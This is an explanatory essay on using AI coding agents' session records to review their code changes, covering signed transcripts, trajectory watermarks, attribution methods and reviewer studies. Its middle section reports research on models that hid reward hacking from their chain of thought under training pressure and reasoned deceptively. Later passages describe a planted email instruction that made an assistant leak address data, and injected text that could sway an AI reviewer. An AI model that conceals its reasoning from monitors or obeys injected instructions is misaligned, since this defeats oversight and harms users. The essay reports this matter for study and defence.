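Anthropic's server transcript meets that condition and includes a partial check. When the harness resends the earlier conversation, Anthropic compares the model's supposed replies with the ones it captured. It labels any reply it can't match as unverified. Normal processing can also cause a mismatch, so the label doesn't prove tampering. Tool results have no similar check, so the transcript shows that the model received certain text as the contents of `refunds.py`, but not that the file contained that text.

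### Marking a trajectory with TrajMark

Sometimes a reviewer gets only an unsigned list of an agent's actions. *TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) hides two kinds of evidence in the actions themselves. One identifies the deployment that produced a set of runs, and the other shows roughly where someone has edited a run.

The owner's mark is a label w of six bits, which allows 64 different labels. It relies on the fact that an agent can read a file in more than one way. When the agent is about to read a file, TrajMark uses a secret key and the file's name to produce six more bits, a, and a single masking bit, m. It then computes:

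`b = (a · w + m) mod 2`

If w is 101100, a is 100110 and m is 1, then w and a both have a 1 in the same two positions, so b = (2 + 1) mod 2 = 1. TrajMark then picks the way of reading that stands for 1. Someone with the key can recover b from the recorded action, which gives one equation about the label. Six independent equations, which can come from several runs, determine all six bits.

To detect edits, TrajMark adds read-only actions, called seals, at certain points in the run. The key and the actions since the last seal determine what each seal should be. If someone later changes a protected action, the seal no longer matches, and the verifier can identify which stretch of the run to examine.

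Zeng and colleagues tested this with three agents and three models. They recovered the correct label in all 27 groups of unedited runs and detected between 95.5% and 100% of single edits. Marked agents solved 26.9% of their tasks and unmarked ones 26.3%, so the marks did not noticeably reduce performance. But the marks can affect the text an agent receives, because two ways of reading the same file may return different text.

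The seals protect the order and targets of edits and test runs. The main weakness for a reviewer is that they don't cover the names of files the agent read while exploring, its full commands or the output. In the shop, someone could alter the record to show the agent reading `refunds.py` instead of the surcharge file, and the seals would still match.

Anyone with the secret key can also forge a mark, and an ordinary failure during the run can trigger an alarm. Zeng and colleagues themselves recommend signed logs wherever a trusted logger is available.

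### The history of each snippet

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that organizes its record around the code instead of the session. A model writes a program and tests, runs the tests, and repairs the program when one fails. After each repair, the system compares the old and new code. It keeps the old version of every changed snippet and links the new version to the failed test, the error text and the model's explanation. A reviewer can hover over a snippet in the code viewer to see which failure came before each change.

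If the shop's agent had worked this way and a test for fractions of a cent had failed, the reviewer could see that the rounding code came from the repair that followed. The error text would be reliable because TraceCoder takes it directly from the test run, but the explanation is the model's own account. Every snippet changed in a repair is also linked to the same failed test, even if the model only tidied it up, so a record of what happened just before a line changed is not enough to establish what influenced it.

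Alssadi and colleagues tried TraceCoder on 30 small programming tasks, such as converting Roman numerals. On average, 30% of the snippets had a repair history. The other 70% came from the first draft, and the record doesn't explain why the model wrote them as it did. The programs were also new, so the test doesn't show how an agent searches an existing repository.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

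Storage is the smallest burden of keeping these records. TraceCoder's databases were typically 52 to 68 kilobytes, and the largest was 480 kilobytes. Full session records are bigger but still mostly text. They are much harder to read than to store, since SWE-chat sessions average about 650 logged events.

A developer's privacy is harder to protect because a transcript contains whatever they typed, including drafts, mistakes and complaints, and an employer may be able to read it years later.

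Transcripts can also contain passwords. If a tool reads a settings file with a password in it, Claude Code writes the password to the local transcript in plain text. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in its server transcripts either. It suggests denying the agent access to such files to keep their passwords out of transcripts.

Anyone who publishes transcripts has to clean them. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran one program to find names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to find passwords and access keys. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which reuses the cleaned data, describes another round of redaction and the removal of raw session logs that developers had saved in their repositories.

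Redacting a record makes it safer to share but can remove something that affected the agent's work. It also changes the text, so the original signature no longer matches. An organization that wants to share signed records therefore has to sign the redacted copy separately and restrict access to the original.

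## Finding out what influenced a change

A session record can show that an agent read a file before it changed the code, but not whether the file made any difference. Suppose that the agent in the shop had opened `CONTRIBUTING.md`, and that its new version of `charge` rounded every amount to whole cents, as the guide requires. A reviewer might reason like this:

1. The agent read the guide.
2. The change follows the guide's rule.
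3. Therefore, the guide shaped the change.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the agent would have been less likely to write the change this way without the guide, and neither the record nor the diff establishes that.

The model may have already known the convention. Programmers often store money as whole cents because computers can't represent most decimal fractions exactly, and a model has probably seen this many times in training. In the SWE-CC test, having the project's rules barely changed how often agents followed programming style rules, so an agent that follows one after reading it would usually have followed it anyway. The rules made a much bigger difference to commits, so following a commit rule is better evidence that the agent used the file.

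Another file may contain the same rule, so the agent could have taken it from either. The agent may also have read the guide too late for the rule to affect the code. For example, it might open the guide only after writing the rounding code and running the tests, to find out how to format the commit message. The guide would still be on the list of files read, and the change would still agree with it.

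The opposite mistake is also possible, because a change can contradict a file that influenced it. Suppose the agent reads the guide's rule about whole cents, wrongly concludes that amounts arrive in dollars, and multiplies a value by 100 when it was already in cents. The change violates the guide, but the agent wouldn't have made it without reading the guide.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds text that caused the model to produce it. The misread guide contributed to the change but did not support it. The reviewer finds text that supports the change and concludes that this text contributed to it.

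### What the agent declares

Asking the agent is the easiest way to find out what influenced a change, but it gives the weakest evidence. The model has no log of what affected its edit, so it answers from the text still in its context window. Files that merely agree with the change can look the same in its answer as files that caused it. Agents also leave things out. *ContextBench* found that they did not declare all the needed code they had seen.

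Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, called a chain of thought. This is better evidence than a list written afterwards, because the reasoning is in the prompt when the model writes the edit and can affect it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had a second model read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini as it worked on coding tasks. The second model could catch cheating far more effectively this way than by checking actions and outputs alone, even when it was the weaker GPT-4o. So if the shop's agent wrote "the guide requires whole cents, so I'll round here" just before the edit, a reviewer would have a good reason to think the guide influenced it.

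If the reasoning doesn't mention the guide, that is much weaker evidence that the guide had no effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the training process could see a model's written reasoning and put pressure on it. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. The share of these shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

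Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, even though signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones went from 11 out of every 100 at the start to 46 out of every 126 at the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

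The run was small, didn't contribute to any released model, and measured unmentioned shortcuts rather than unmentioned files. Training is unlikely to discourage an agent from mentioning a contribution guide, so these percentages don't apply to the shop. However, even at the start of training, about one shortcut in nine did not appear in the reasoning at all.

Less obvious training choices can also make reasoning less informative:

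- *Monitoring monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists penalties for long reasoning, which encourage a model to compress it. It also notes that larger models may rely on written reasoning less.
- *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a test in which a model had to keep track of coin flips. A length penalty pushed it into abbreviations that no longer had one clear meaning to a reader.
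- *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a more troubling effect from a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version during training. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

A length penalty seems the most relevant to the shop, because a model that has learned to keep its reasoning short will probably leave out unremarkable details, such as which file a convention came from.

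Reviewers usually can't tell whether a model's training included pressure of this kind. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several accidents at Anthropic and warns that misleading reasoning could make intentional misbehavior look like a mistake. Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes.

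### Timing and matching text

The order of events in a trajectory is more reliable than the agent's account of it, because the harness records that order as the agent works. This order is most useful for ruling files out. If the agent wrote the rounding code at step 12 and first opened the guide at step 15, reading the guide can't have affected that edit. It may still have affected the final change, for example by leading the agent to leave the code as it was.

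The guide's text could also have reached the model earlier by another route. An instruction file might have imported it, a search might have printed the relevant line, or a subagent might have mentioned the rule in its answer. The reviewer has to check all of these before ruling out the guide as an influence.

Timing alone can't show that a file influenced an edit, because an agent typically reads several files before each one. A distinctive name can narrow down which file did. If the contributor guide says to round with a function called `settle_cents`, and the agent's new code calls it, the agent probably got the name from the guide.

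The match is evidence of where the agent got the name, but not necessarily of what influenced the rest of the edit. The agent may have learned the function's name from the guide but decided to round because of a failed test. If the name later appears in a second file, the first appearance doesn't show which of the two the model relied on. If a warning in the guide leads the agent to leave `refunds.py` alone, the diff contains nothing to match.

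### Running the task with and without the file

The most direct way to test a file's influence is to remove the file and run the task again. A single rerun isn't enough, because the outcome can change by chance, as it sometimes did when Ben Sghaier and colleagues repeated tasks with the same release of Qwen Code.

Suppose someone runs the shop task 20 times with the guide in the prompt and 20 times without it, starting from the same code each time. With the guide, 18 runs store whole cents, compared with 5 without it.

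```
with the guide:      18/20 = 0.90
without the guide:    5/20 = 0.25
difference:           0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65

standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.118
95% interval   = 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.118 ≈ 0.42 to 0.88
```

The guide raises how often the model stores whole cents by about 65 percentage points. The interval is wide because there were only 20 runs, and approximate because the formula works less well with so few runs and a rate as high as 90%. Still, the whole interval is far above zero, so the guide clearly matters for this task, model and harness. The five runs without the guide show how often the model stores whole cents anyway.

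The experiment measures a tendency over many runs, but the reviewer may want to know about one past run, in which the agent read the guide and stored whole cents. The agent might have stored whole cents in that run even without the guide.

The results do put limits on how likely this is. If the measured rates are exact, 90 of 100 runs with the guide store whole cents, and 25 of those 100 would have done so without it. If all 25 are among the 90 successful runs, the other 65 needed the guide. If the 10 runs that failed with the guide would all have succeeded without it, only 15 of the 25 are among the 90, and the other 75 needed it. So between 65 and 75 of the 90 successful runs, or 72% to 83%, depended on the guide.

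Those are good odds, but the experiment can't show whether the past run depended on the guide. The odds also apply only if the past run resembled the test runs. If it came at the end of a long session or used an older version of the harness, the guide might have had a different effect.

Repeated runs are also expensive. In the ETH Zurich experiment on instruction files, Claude Code cost about $1.15 per task without a file. At that price, using 40 runs to test one file's effect on one change would cost about $46.

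### When two files contain the same rule

Removing one file at a time can miss influence completely. Suppose that `test_charge.py` also contained a test that rejects fractions of a cent, and that the agent always read both files. The results might be:

| Guide | Test for whole cents | Runs that store whole cents |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 18 of 20 |
| removed | present | 18 of 20 |
| present | removed | 18 of 20 |
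| removed | removed | 5 of 20 |

Removing either the guide or the test alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the rate from 90% to 25%. Someone who removed one file at a time might therefore conclude that neither mattered. When removing a file has no effect, that shows only that the agent didn't need it while everything else was in place.

Testing every combination solves this problem but quickly becomes impractical. Ten files have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million.

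*ContextCite* handles this by testing a random sample of combinations. Researchers had already used similar methods to find which features of an input, or which training examples, affect a model's prediction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted them to the text in a language model's prompt, and later work on agents builds on theirs. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the context into parts, usually sentences.
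2. Choose a random set of parts to keep, so that each part has an even chance of being removed.
3. Give the model only those parts and calculate the probability p that it would produce its original response, word for word.
4. Repeat this with other random sets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the parts that were present.

The linear model has this form:

`log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d`

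v₁ is 1 if the first part was present and 0 if it wasn't, and so on for all d parts. The weight w₁ is the first part's score. A high score means the original response was much more likely when that part was present. The left side uses log(p / (1 − p)) because a probability must be between 0 and 1, while the sum on the right can take any value.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a few sentences usually matter, even in a long context. They therefore fit the weights with LASSO, a method that sets most weights to zero unless the data strongly support another value, and this greatly reduces the number of trials needed. In one example, a model used a 98-sentence text to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. 32 random removals were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 trials.

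Random removal can also detect the two files in the shop, because on average both are missing in a quarter of the trials. In the simplest case, the fit gives each file half of their combined effect. That is better than zero, but it wrongly predicts that removing one file would do half the damage. Removing one would do none, because either file is enough, and a linear model can't express that.

If the model answers from its training and not from the context, removing sentences from the context changes the answer little, so none of them gets a high score. The method can therefore, in principle, detect the first problem with the reviewer's argument, that the model may already have known the convention.

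The main tests of *ContextCite* used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which answered questions about supplied documents or summarized news articles. Each test involved one response to one prompt, which is much simpler than a coding session.

### Editing a frozen transcript

An agent's context contains its own earlier messages as well as files, which makes the effect of removing a file harder to interpret. Suppose the shop's agent reads the guide at step 4, writes "I'll store whole cents" at step 5, and edits `charge.py` at step 6. There are two ways to remove the guide.

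One way to test the guide's influence is to rerun the whole task without it. The message at step 5 may never appear, and the agent may search differently or find the rule in a code comment instead. This measures the guide's total effect, including its effect on what the agent does next.

The other method is to delete the guide's text, leave the rest of the transcript unchanged, and calculate how likely the model is to write the same edit. The probability may barely fall because the message at step 5 is still there. That result would suggest that the guide didn't matter, even though the agent wrote the message because of it. This method measures only the direct effect of the guide's text when the agent made the edit.

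Using the frozen transcript takes less compute and stays closer to the past run the reviewer cares about. But the edited transcript describes a run that never happened, and it may be odd, for example if the agent refers to a guide that is no longer there.

Most recent work on agents uses frozen transcripts. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay a finished run one step at a time. After each step, they calculate how likely the model now is to take the action that it eventually took. The step's score is the increase:

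`score(i) = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)`

The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring steps. A sentence ranks higher if removing it makes the action less likely, and also if the sentence alone makes the action likely.

In one case, a user asked an assistant to read an email that contained a planted instruction to send private address data to someone else, and the assistant obeyed. The method gave the highest score to the step that returned the email and, within that email, to the planted instruction. The same method could help someone investigating a prompt injection in a repository.

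However, the scores depend on the order of events. If the shop's agent reads both the guide and a test that requires the same thing, whichever it reads first gets nearly all the credit, because the first makes the edit likely and the second adds little.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they had constructed, all with the open model Llama-3.1-70B. All five human annotators had marked the method's top-ranked sentence as important in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for *ContextCite*. Those percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference could easily be chance. The annotators were also judging which sentences had probably driven the action, and nobody knew the true answer.

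*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 1,351 runs. For each run, a language model marked one earlier component, such as a message or a tool call with its result, as the main cause of an action. The researchers then checked how often two simple methods ranked that component first. One method replays the run step by step, as Qian and colleagues do, and the other removes one component at a time from the frozen transcript.

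| Type of action | Step-by-step replay | Removing one component |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe actions, planted instructions in tool results | 35% | 60% |
| Unsafe actions, conversations over several turns | 31% | 60% |

The paper says ordinary actions are consistently easier to explain than unsafe ones with both methods, but its figures show the opposite for removal. Redundancy may be the reason. The main cause of an ordinary action is often the user's request. The agent tends to repeat or act on that request in later steps, so removing the original leaves plenty of clues, whereas an attacker's instruction may appear only once. Chen, Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

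Both methods often miss the marked cause, even though short runs made the task easier. The runs in these three groups average about 7 to 22 components, whereas the coding sessions in SWE-chat average about 650 logged events. Some of the misses may not be errors, because the labels are a model's judgments about the cause, not measured effects.

All of these methods depend on how likely the model was to produce a particular piece of text, which is easiest to calculate with a model that anyone can download. A reviewer who can't get these probabilities for the agent's own model could use a smaller one as a stand-in. *AttriBoT* (2024) tested this as a way to reduce computation and found that smaller stand-ins gave less faithful results.

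### Tracing unsafe code to its origin

Another agent's work can also influence a change. If the shop's agent copies a payment function from a second agent, which had copied it from a third, the record of the last session shows only the last copy. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Yu and Cui, October 2026) tests a way to find which agent, and which version of its program, introduced an unsafe piece of code.

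The researchers built 85 scenarios in which three to seven agents repeatedly revised their own programs and copied functions from each other. The programs decided how to handle incoming requests. At a known point, the researchers introduced a change that let one kind of request skip a confirmation step. They hid the records of which agent had copied what, so the method had only the saved versions of each program and their timestamps.

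The method works backwards:

1. It finds the first unsafe version of the program under investigation.
2. It picks the three other agents whose version of the relevant function looks most similar, and takes up to two versions from each.
3. It puts each of these versions into the program in place of the original function, then runs the result on a fixed set of inputs. A version matches only if the program behaves exactly as before on all of them, including those that have nothing to do with the unsafe change.
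4. It selects the earliest match and repeats the search from there, until it finds no earlier source.

Step 3 checks whether a flaw was copied, since two agents can introduce the same flaw independently. If they did, their programs will probably differ in how they handle other requests. The last step is necessary because the first match may be an agent that only passed the code on.

| Method | Correct answers in 158 cases |
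|---|---|
| Choose the most similar program text | 20.9% |
| Choose the earliest unsafe version | 42.4% |
| Match behavior, without tracing further back | 77.2% |
| Full method | 96.8% |

The first two rows show that text and timing prove little on their own. Agents often rewrote the code they copied, which made it look less like its true source. In many scenarios, an unrelated agent had introduced the same flaw before the true source did, so choosing the earliest version gave the wrong answer. When the search started after the program had been revised further, text similarity found only 5.1% of the origins, while the full method's accuracy didn't change.

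Yu and Cui refined the method on these same scenarios, so 96.8% may be somewhat optimistic. The method also got all 34 cases right in a new set, but these involved the same kind of program. With two other kinds of error, it was right in 9 of 11 cases. Real repositories are larger and messier than these programs, in which the researchers had already identified the relevant function.

The method depends heavily on having the right history to search. Yu and Cui deleted the true source's saved versions in the 135 cases where the code had come from another agent. The method then reported no outside source in only 7 cases. In the other 128, it named the wrong agent because another program had passed the same tests.

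## Reviewing a change with the agent's record

A reviewer can often reject a bad change without knowing what caused it. The agent's record may still help the reviewer find defects that are hard to see in the diff.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues tested whether trajectories help AI reviewers find defects. They had three coding agents attempt the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and kept all 339 implementations with their trajectories. The review tools in Codex and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot then reviewed every implementation. Both tools used GPT-5.6 Sol and could inspect the whole repository as well as the diff.

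To score the reviews, the researchers needed a list of known problems, but public projects with recorded agent sessions had few comments from human reviewers. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each implementation with the benchmark's own solution and write comments about the problems it found. This produced 882 reference comments, which the reviewers never saw. To check this method, the researchers used it with GPT-5.5 on 100 pull requests (proposed changes) written by people. It recovered 81% of the 126 comments human reviewers had made.

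Recall here is the share of reference comments that a review also raised. The table gives averages over the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. "Task failures" are the 51 reference comments that explain why an implementation failed the benchmark's tests.

| What the reviewer used besides the code | Recall, all comments | Recall, task failures | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
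| Nothing | 23.03% | 22.90% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Full trajectory | 25.87% | not reported | not reported |
| The request and the agent's messages | 29.03% | 30.81% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Evidence it selected from the trajectory | 27.83% | 31.65% | $0.60–0.91 |
| A map of questions linked to evidence | 30.35% | 40.40% | $1.13–2.06 |
| The trajectory, after a first look at the code | 27.08% | 32.49% | $0.71–1.06 |

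The full trajectory raised recall in four of the six combinations. In the other two, where the tools reviewed code by GPT-5.6 Sol, recall fell by 1.08 and 0.54 percentage points, or two comments and one comment out of 185. With drops that small, the trajectory probably made no difference there.

The reviewers opened only about 10% of the full trajectory's text, which may be why the more selective methods did better. The map turns the trajectory into about eight questions, each citing the events behind it and naming code to check. The reviewer investigates these questions and also reviews the code separately. This takes a median of 3.2 to 7.1 minutes, compared with 1.9 to 2.4 minutes for the diff alone. The request and the agent's messages took far less effort to review and gave nearly the same overall recall as the map, but the map did much better on task failures. With only 51 comments about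 task failures, though, a few lucky finds could account for much of that lead.

### A false assumption about hooks

One case shows how a message can lead to a defect. The task was to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects, so that it would keep the valid parts of an input when other parts failed to convert. Developers using cattrs can register a hook, which is their own function for building objects of a particular type.

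The coding agent decided to write a separate conversion path and leave the existing one alone. It wrote that the new path would still use registered hooks. The reviewer tested this claim with a hook that returned an object containing 999 whatever the input. The existing path returned 999, but the new one returned 1, the value in the input, so it had skipped the hook.

This defect is easy to miss because 1 looks like a correct conversion. The reviewer learned what to test from the agent's message, and the test proved that the defect existed.

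A failed test can also help a reviewer decide what to check. In a task on the web framework FastAPI, the trajectory showed that the agent had fixed a bug in how nested settings override each other. The reviewer tried another arrangement of nested settings and found that the code treated an unset option as switched off.

### What the experiment leaves open

The comparison has a flaw that affects all of the gains. A trajectory includes the developer's original request, but the reviewers who saw only the code got no description of the task. The request should help a reviewer by itself, and Luo and colleagues didn't test the diff with only the request added. They report that nearly all of the map's questions also cite later events, but this doesn't show that a reviewer with the diff and the request would have missed the same problems. Human reviewers normally know what a change is for, so the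 trajectory may add less for them.

GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the reference comments, did the reviewing and judged which comments matched, so problems it tends to overlook could be missing from the whole experiment.

The researchers didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. But reviewers made 1,994 comments with the map and 1,945 without it, so the higher recall with the map didn't come from commenting much more.

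### How people review agents' changes

The studies of people below cover parts of the same question, but none gave participants a trajectory and counted the defects they found in the code.

The closest study is *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real agent sessions, such as what had gone wrong and why. With an ordinary log, participants answered 76% correctly and took 99.7 seconds per question. With a diagram of the agent's steps, they answered 95% correctly in 44.0 seconds. The researchers were testing their own diagram tool, and they measured how well people understood a session, not whether they could find bugs in its result. Still, an ordinary log seems to be a poor format for people as well as for AI reviewers.

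The best evidence on defects caught comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. According to the instructions, these checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Most of them did check the code, but often in ways that couldn't reveal the defect:

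| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Got evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes happened without a targeted check. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example wouldn't.

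Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so these figures don't show that slower reviewers catch more. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% is weak evidence about other kinds of defect.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The researchers think reviewers became less careful out of habit. Part of their evidence is that approvals of human-written changes fell over the same period. However, better code from the agents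 would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality.

Some agent-written changes get no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that sometimes merge changes without review. In these projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes went unreviewed, compared with 8% to 14% of human-written changes. Unreviewed tests can be a risk because an attacker can hide code in them that an agent will run.

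Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code doesn't seem to help much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for one complicated piece, but scanned it no more closely. Fourteen used the prompt shown in the label to check the code against it or to understand what the code was for. The study didn't measure whether anyone found more defects. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers. An AI label had no clear effect on which revisions the developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

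Few teams seem ready to use agents' records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' output, but only 20% said they log or audit what agents do.

### Reviewing the change to the shop

Suppose a reviewer of the shop's new currency parameter has the request, the five-line diff, the repository and the session record. The reviewer could work through six steps.

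Before opening the record, the reviewer lists what the change should have needed. A search for callers of `charge` finds `refunds.py` and `test_charge.py`. A search of the project's documents for "money" finds the contribution guide. The request also raises the question of which currency a refund should use, which no search can answer.

Listing the needed files before reading the agent's record matters because the record shows only where the agent went. A reviewer who starts with the record may not think about the places the agent never visited. The experiment by Luo and colleagues does not support this argument. The method in which reviewers looked at the code before the trajectory had the lowest recall of the four selective methods. However, the methods also differed in other ways, and none required a list of needed files.

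The second step is to compare the list with what the agent read:

| Needed file | What the record shows | What the reviewer does next |
|---|---|---|
| `charge.py` | Read shortly before the edit | Reviews the edit as usual |
| `test_charge.py` | Read, then lost in compaction | Checks whether any test uses euros |
| `refunds.py` | Path in a search result, never opened | Opens it and tries a refund |
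| `CONTRIBUTING.md` | Nothing | Reads the rules on money and checks the recorded amounts |

An unread file is a reason to check the change further, but it doesn't prove a mistake. Many changes are correct even though the agent skipped a file, and the record may be missing parts, such as a subagent session.

Third, the reviewer checks which instruction files applied. File names differ between products, so the catalogue by Robbes and colleagues is a useful starting point. It lists `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md`, `.cursorrules`, `copilot-instructions.md` and others. The reviewer looks for these files in the version of the repository that the agent started from, then checks the session log to see which ones the harness loaded. In the shop, none of them contained the rule about whole cents.

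The fourth step is to identify any text the agent read from sources the project has no reason to trust. This includes web pages, bug reports from strangers, downloaded libraries and lines that outside contributors added. Git can show which commit last changed a line, but anyone can put a false name on a commit, so the reviewer should also check who approved the commit. If untrusted text contains instructions, the reviewer looks for agent actions that the request doesn't explain, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address. This step won't catch an attack that ran without passing any text to the model.

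Fifth, the reviewer tests the agent's stated assumptions. Suppose the agent wrote, just before its edit, that existing callers would keep working because the currency defaults to dollars. The reviewer can test that by charging a customer in euros and then making the same call that `refunds.py` makes:

```
charge(customer, 1999, currency="EUR")   # records 1839.08 euro cents
charge(customer, -1999)                  # records -1999 US cents
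```

The euro charge is still on the customer's account, next to a separate refund in dollars. The first line also shows the fraction of a cent, so the reviewer has found both defects with two calls.

The agent's closing message also needs checking. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions sometimes claim changes that the diff doesn't contain. Serious mismatches were rare, at 1.7% of pull requests, and a reviewer can spot some of them by checking whether the diff is empty.

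The reviewer can now reject the change. The sixth step, rerunning the task with context added or removed, makes sense only if the cause matters to the team. For example, the team might want to know whether to load the contribution guide automatically, or whether a suspicious comment affected the payment code. Repeated runs with and without the relevant text can help answer either question.

Many runs can be worthwhile for a change to payment code, but not for a typo fix on a help page. Large companies already sort changes by risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of each change and merges qualifying ones after automatic checks. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. A team could use a similar estimate to decide which changes get all six steps.

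### What software can do, and what supports each step

| Step | What software can do | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| List the needed context | Find callers and search documents, but not settle unstated requirements | Reasoning |
| Compare it with what the agent read | Match file paths and text against the record | Reasoning |
| Check the instruction files | Read the harness's log | Reasoning |
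| Identify untrusted text | List outside sources and who changed each line | Reasoning |
| Test stated assumptions | Propose tests and run them | Experiment with AI reviewers, indirect evidence from people |
| Rerun the task | Run and score the trials | Controlled comparison can measure influence, but nobody in these studies tested it as part of review |

The indirect evidence comes from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants mostly failed because they didn't test a relevant risk. An agent's stated assumption gives the reviewer a specific risk to test.

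An AI reviewer can do much of this work, but it may have trouble spotting a forgotten caller. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs in GitHub projects. The best one found 79.6% of the bugs that people caught before merging and 64.2% of those they caught only afterwards. Bugs that required reasoning about code in other places were harder to find. An ordinary search for callers is worth running even after an AI reviewer has approved the change.

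Asking the original agent to check its own work is a weaker substitute. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers, the groups that asked for such checks most often did the least command-line testing themselves. This may be a coincidence in such a small sample, but replacing one's own testing with the agent's checks would be a poor choice in the shop, where the agent had already run the tests and they had passed.

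### Could a persuasive record mislead the reviewer?

A trajectory contains the agent's explanation of why its change is right. In the shop example, that explanation ends with passing tests, which could reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have checked refunds.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 developers real code changes, each with an AI reviewer's recommendation to accept or reject it. The recommendation came alone, with review comments, or with comments and explanations attached to specific lines. Developers trusted the AI most when they saw both comments and explanations, but they agreed with it most often (89.22% of the time) when they saw only the comments. Both trust and agreement were lowest when the recommendation came alone.

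So explanations persuade people, although the most detailed ones may also have made them question the recommendation more. Agreeing with the AI isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may be right. A coding agent's account of its own work might be more or less convincing than a reviewing tool's explanations.

The experiment with AI reviewers gives weak evidence of the same problem. In one of the six combinations, reviewers with only the code raised 28 reference comments that reviewers with the map missed. The trajectory may have distracted reviewers from those defects, but two reviews of the same code will differ somewhat by chance. Reviewers with the map raised 58 comments that the others missed, so withholding the record would have lost more comments than it gained.

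The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed distrusted agents' summaries and preferred records of observable actions, which is sensible when a reviewer needs proof. But giving AI reviewers both the request and the agent's messages raised their recall by six percentage points. The messages may have helped by stating assumptions that the reviewers could test. A reviewer can use the messages to decide what to check without assuming they are true.

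### Could injected text reach the AI reviewer?

The other objection applies to automated review. A trajectory contains the text of files and web pages that the coding agent read, so it can contain an attacker's instructions. An instruction in a comment to treat a payment change as safe might fool the coding agent and then the reviewing agent. The risk remains if the reviewing agent is given only the diff, because it can open the same files in the repository. But the trajectory adds material from outside the repository that the reviewing agent might never have seen otherwise.

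Luo and colleagues recommend access controls and scanning for secrets before anyone shares a trajectory. They didn't test reviewers on trajectories with planted instructions, so the success rate of such an attack is unknown.

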